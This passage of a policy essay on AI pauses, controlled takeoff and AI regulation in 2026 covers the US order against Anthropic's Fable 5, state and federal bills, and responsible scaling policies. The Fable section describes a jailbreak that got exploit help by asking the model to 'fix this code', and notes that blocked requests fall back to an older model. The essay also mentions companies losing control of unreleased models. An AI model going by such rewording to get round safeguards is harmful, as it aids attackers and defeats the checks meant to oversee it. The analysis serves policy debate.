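Controlled takeoff also has an enforcement problem. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines a threat by each country to destroy both countries' data centres if the other cheats. If the United States pulled ahead, China would suffer certain and enormous economic losses by carrying out the threat, and the United States could copy its best models elsewhere first. Forethought concludes that China would do better to race, which makes the threat hard to believe. Anyone who rejects a shutdown because countries could never agree to it therefore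 has to explain how they would agree to a controlled takeoff.

### Creating the option

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took a position between calling for a pause and ruling one out. Its *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, discusses the possibility that AI will soon design and build its own successors. It says the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that society and safety research can keep up. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it.

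That option did not exist when Anthropic described it. Several well-funded companies in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it, and who decides. Anthropic says a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and whoever cheats might take the lead. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips. But they insist that those chips be located first, and nobody has done that yet.

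Anthropic doesn't consider any of this impossible in principle. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a US–Soviet agreement to eliminate a class of missiles, as proof that rivals can build a verification system. But it says that such systems took decades and that AI leaves less time. Its institute promised to help create one through research and meetings with governments and other companies. Much as Wentworth might plan shelves before he has any wood, *When AI builds itself* treats a pause as an option that people might be able to create.

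Readers disagreed about how much Anthropic had offered. A commenter on *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* pointed out that wanting the option to pause later is different from wanting a pause now. Wanting the option can sound like hedging to someone who expects disaster, but it is a sensible precaution to someone who expects AI to go well with such precautions and thinks a pause now might waste an opportunity. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in continuing until its competitors stop.

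The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) is more critical of the controls themselves. It points out that the US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians so that it could continue spying. Anyone who builds the controls for a pause would have to prevent similar abuse.

Later in 2026, the essay *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* called a pause or slowdown "pretty likely" after a string of security incidents, though its author had grown warier of wanting one. One reader thought containment would take a significant but not impossible amount of political will.

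If the will does appear, it may appear suddenly. *The Scramble* notes that countries spent three years negotiating the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and two more putting it into effect. It expects a US president's first serious decision about superintelligence to be more like the Cuban Missile Crisis, when about fifteen people made the key choices in thirteen days. Nobody could locate the world's AI chips and design a system of inspections in thirteen days, so a president could choose a verified halt only if others had already done most of that work.

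## Is "just regulate it" a fabricated option?

Governments can pass laws about AI, and some already have, so "just regulate it" describes a real action. But as with the price cap, the outcome people expect from it may be invented. Limited searches found nobody applying Sabien's term to AI regulation, though critics of regulation make the same kind of argument.

### The imagined regulator

Some critics say that people who want AI regulated imagine an ideal regulator and forget what existing governments are like. Demsetz made much the same complaint about economists. One difficulty is that a real agency has to find staff. A LessWrong commenter thought that whoever runs a powerful AI regulator must understand AI very well, and that the people who do would probably hate the job. The commenter thought this problem could be solved, but only if someone worked on it.

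A real agency may also come to serve the companies it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. Another participant complained that advocates had written almost nothing about how capture could make an AI catastrophe more likely. The participant also feared that rules strict enough to satisfy the most worried advocates could lead to totalitarian government, or leave alignment to officials who would do it worse than the companies.

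*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an essay on the same forum, tells very short stories about regulation that backfires. Its author intentionally made some of them contradict each other and doesn't expect all of them to come true, but does expect several of the patterns to appear if heavy regulation passes. Stories like these can show that a law might fail, but not how often it would.

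Someone who talks regularly with AI policy specialists replied that nearly all of them had considered such failures, at least the obvious ones. They also pointed out that there are serious proposals between almost no regulation and a full pause, including emergency planning, licensing, reporting requirements and compulsory technical standards. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, discusses two more (2026). Courts could make AI companies pay for the harm their products cause, and the companies would have to carry insurance. Alternatively, the law could require companies to reduce risks but let them choose how.

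The ideal-regulator objection is stronger against some of these proposals than others, because the more a law depends on good judgement inside the agency, the more it matters who would actually work there. A reporting rule needs officials who will read the reports and act on them. A licensing rule needs officials who can tell whether a new model is safe, which the companies often can't.

Another advocate accepted that regulation often goes badly, but compared it to surgery on a patient who will probably die without an operation. The critic objected that people who think everything is doomed should avoid making things worse, because their best hope is that they are mistaken. That is a fair warning against reckless laws, but it isn't evidence that the present arrangement is safe.

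Unregulated development also has to be judged as it actually is. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups sent a letter to the leaders of the US Senate. They wrote that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose. They wanted binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The signatories are campaigners, but their description of unregulated development is more useful than an imaginary market in which every developer is careful.

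### The Fable order

In June 2026 the US government provided a real example for this debate. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

Officials had some reason to be nervous. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic had described Fable as similar in ability to a model it considered too good at finding software flaws to release generally. But a source close to the company says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

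Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. At 5.21 p.m. the next day, 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the government's letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

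The jailbreak Amazon's researchers used was simple. It got Fable to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix what was wrong. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration.

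Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter issue *AI #173*, describes two versions of what officials wanted. In one, Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed this jailbreak. In the other, which officials gave to *WIRED*, Anthropic had to make sure nobody could get round the safeguards at all. Security experts told the magazine that this couldn't be done.

Mowshowitz thought even the first version was impossible. To repair a security flaw, a model has to find it. Anyone who sees the repair can work out what the flaw was and exploit it wherever the old code is still running. So although Fable would refuse a user who typed "hack this server", it might give him much of what he needed if he typed "fix this code". Mowshowitz thought Anthropic could solve this only by no longer blocking similar requests, which would leave no restriction to get around, or by removing much of Fable's ability to program.

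He put the chance of Fable's return by 1 July at slightly under 50%, and it came back that day. The government had lifted the controls on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. But the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

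If Anthropic's figure is right, Mowshowitz was wrong that nobody could fix this jailbreak, and a company can block one known technique without ruining the model. But the new filter also stops harmless requests, as he would have predicted, because a defender's request to find a flaw looks so much like an attacker's. The figure also covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence of what happens when someone words the request differently.

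An odder problem with the repair is that when the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so a blocked user may get the same help unless Opus refuses. Perhaps that help was never dangerous, as Anthropic would say, but then the new filter added very little safety for the inconvenience it caused.

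The stronger demand fits Sabien's idea of a fabricated option much better. In June 2026, no company had a model that programs superbly and that nobody can ever trick into helping an attacker. Anthropic says that complete resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Government officials had to choose between Fable with imperfect safeguards and no Fable, and after 18 days they let it return.

Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing. The law firm Steptoe reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations approved by the White House. The list was secret, and nobody could apply to join it. The government had begun deciding who could use new models before Congress had written any rules for those decisions.

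### From reporting to blocking

The laws states have passed are much milder. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a company's published account of how it assesses and limits the dangers of its models.

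California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish these frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York RAISE Act*, 2026, from the payments news site The Paypers). It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

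Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

These duties can help officials and the public learn what a company is doing, and an embarrassing report may lead the company to be more careful. But they don't require anyone to approve a model before its release. A voter who hears that AI is now regulated and assumes that somebody in government has checked the newest model is imagining a check that these duties don't require. The legislators may not have assumed this. A reporting law can be a sensible first step if officials later use what they learn.

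Members of Congress have proposed to go further. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have set national rules on audits and incident reports, partly to avoid a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would have let the government block unsafe models but would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). People who supported the draft for its blocking power would also have had to accept the loss of the state laws.

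*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills that existed by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Stage | Who tests the models | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
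| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Independent organisations | The developer needs approval first |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | House bill | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious. It would cover models that companies use only internally. Mowshowitz complained in June that Anthropic's own proposals for a federal law had left these out. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. With that power, the government could impose something like a controlled takeoff on American companies, though not on foreign ones.

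None of the three is law. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and just one of them is a Republican. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Passing a strong law is possible, but the phrase "just regulate it" leaves out most of the work required.

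The timing of the SAFE AI Act is another weakness. The Commerce Secretary would gain the power to halt a model by emergency order almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government might be able to stop a model without having the standards and inspectors it is supposed to rely on to decide when to do so. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises due process and reserves the emergency power for serious and immediate danger.

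The Fable order shows why that wording may not be enough. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a fair, transparent process based on technical facts. Its proposals would send most disputes to court but make an exception for imminent risks. Mowshowitz objected that the government had just treated Fable as an imminent risk when, in his view, it wasn't one. An official willing to stretch the word "imminent" could do the same under a carefully written statute, although a judge might then overrule him.

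Misuse of such powers may also lead Congress to restrict them. After the Pentagon used another national security power against Anthropic, the House and Senate drafts of the annual defence bill added limits on that power. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, warned that the government might need emergency powers over AI and find that Congress had restricted them to prevent abuse.

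### Promises to stop

While legislatures were working on these laws, some companies made rules for themselves. Under a responsible scaling policy, a company names abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it would then need. The company promises to stop if a model gains those abilities before the safeguards are ready.

In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended these policies in the essay *RSPs are pauses done right*. A pause that starts today needs conditions for ending it, or the companies will resume when the pressure grows. A conditional pause already includes those conditions. It also requires less of a company at the outset, because the company agrees to stop only if tests show a danger that it may not expect to find.

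Critics charged that such policies make an unsafe course look acceptable. In their view, a company can keep building and call it responsible, while the public relaxes because the company has promised to pause. The two positions are less opposed than they sound. A conditional pause could be a good plan if the tests catch the danger in time and the company actually stops, but the critics doubted that either would happen.

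Outsiders have trouble checking either one. The groups that wrote to the Senate in September 2026 complained that neither lawmakers nor the public could tell whether companies were keeping their own safety commitments. The company also writes the policy itself, so it can change it.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy and dropped its earlier promise to stop on its own whenever its safeguards fell short. The new policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that one careful developer achieves little by stopping while others carry on. That may be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when the promise was new and keeping it required no sacrifice. People who had counted on the promise instead of seeking other safeguards were relying on a pause that might never happen.
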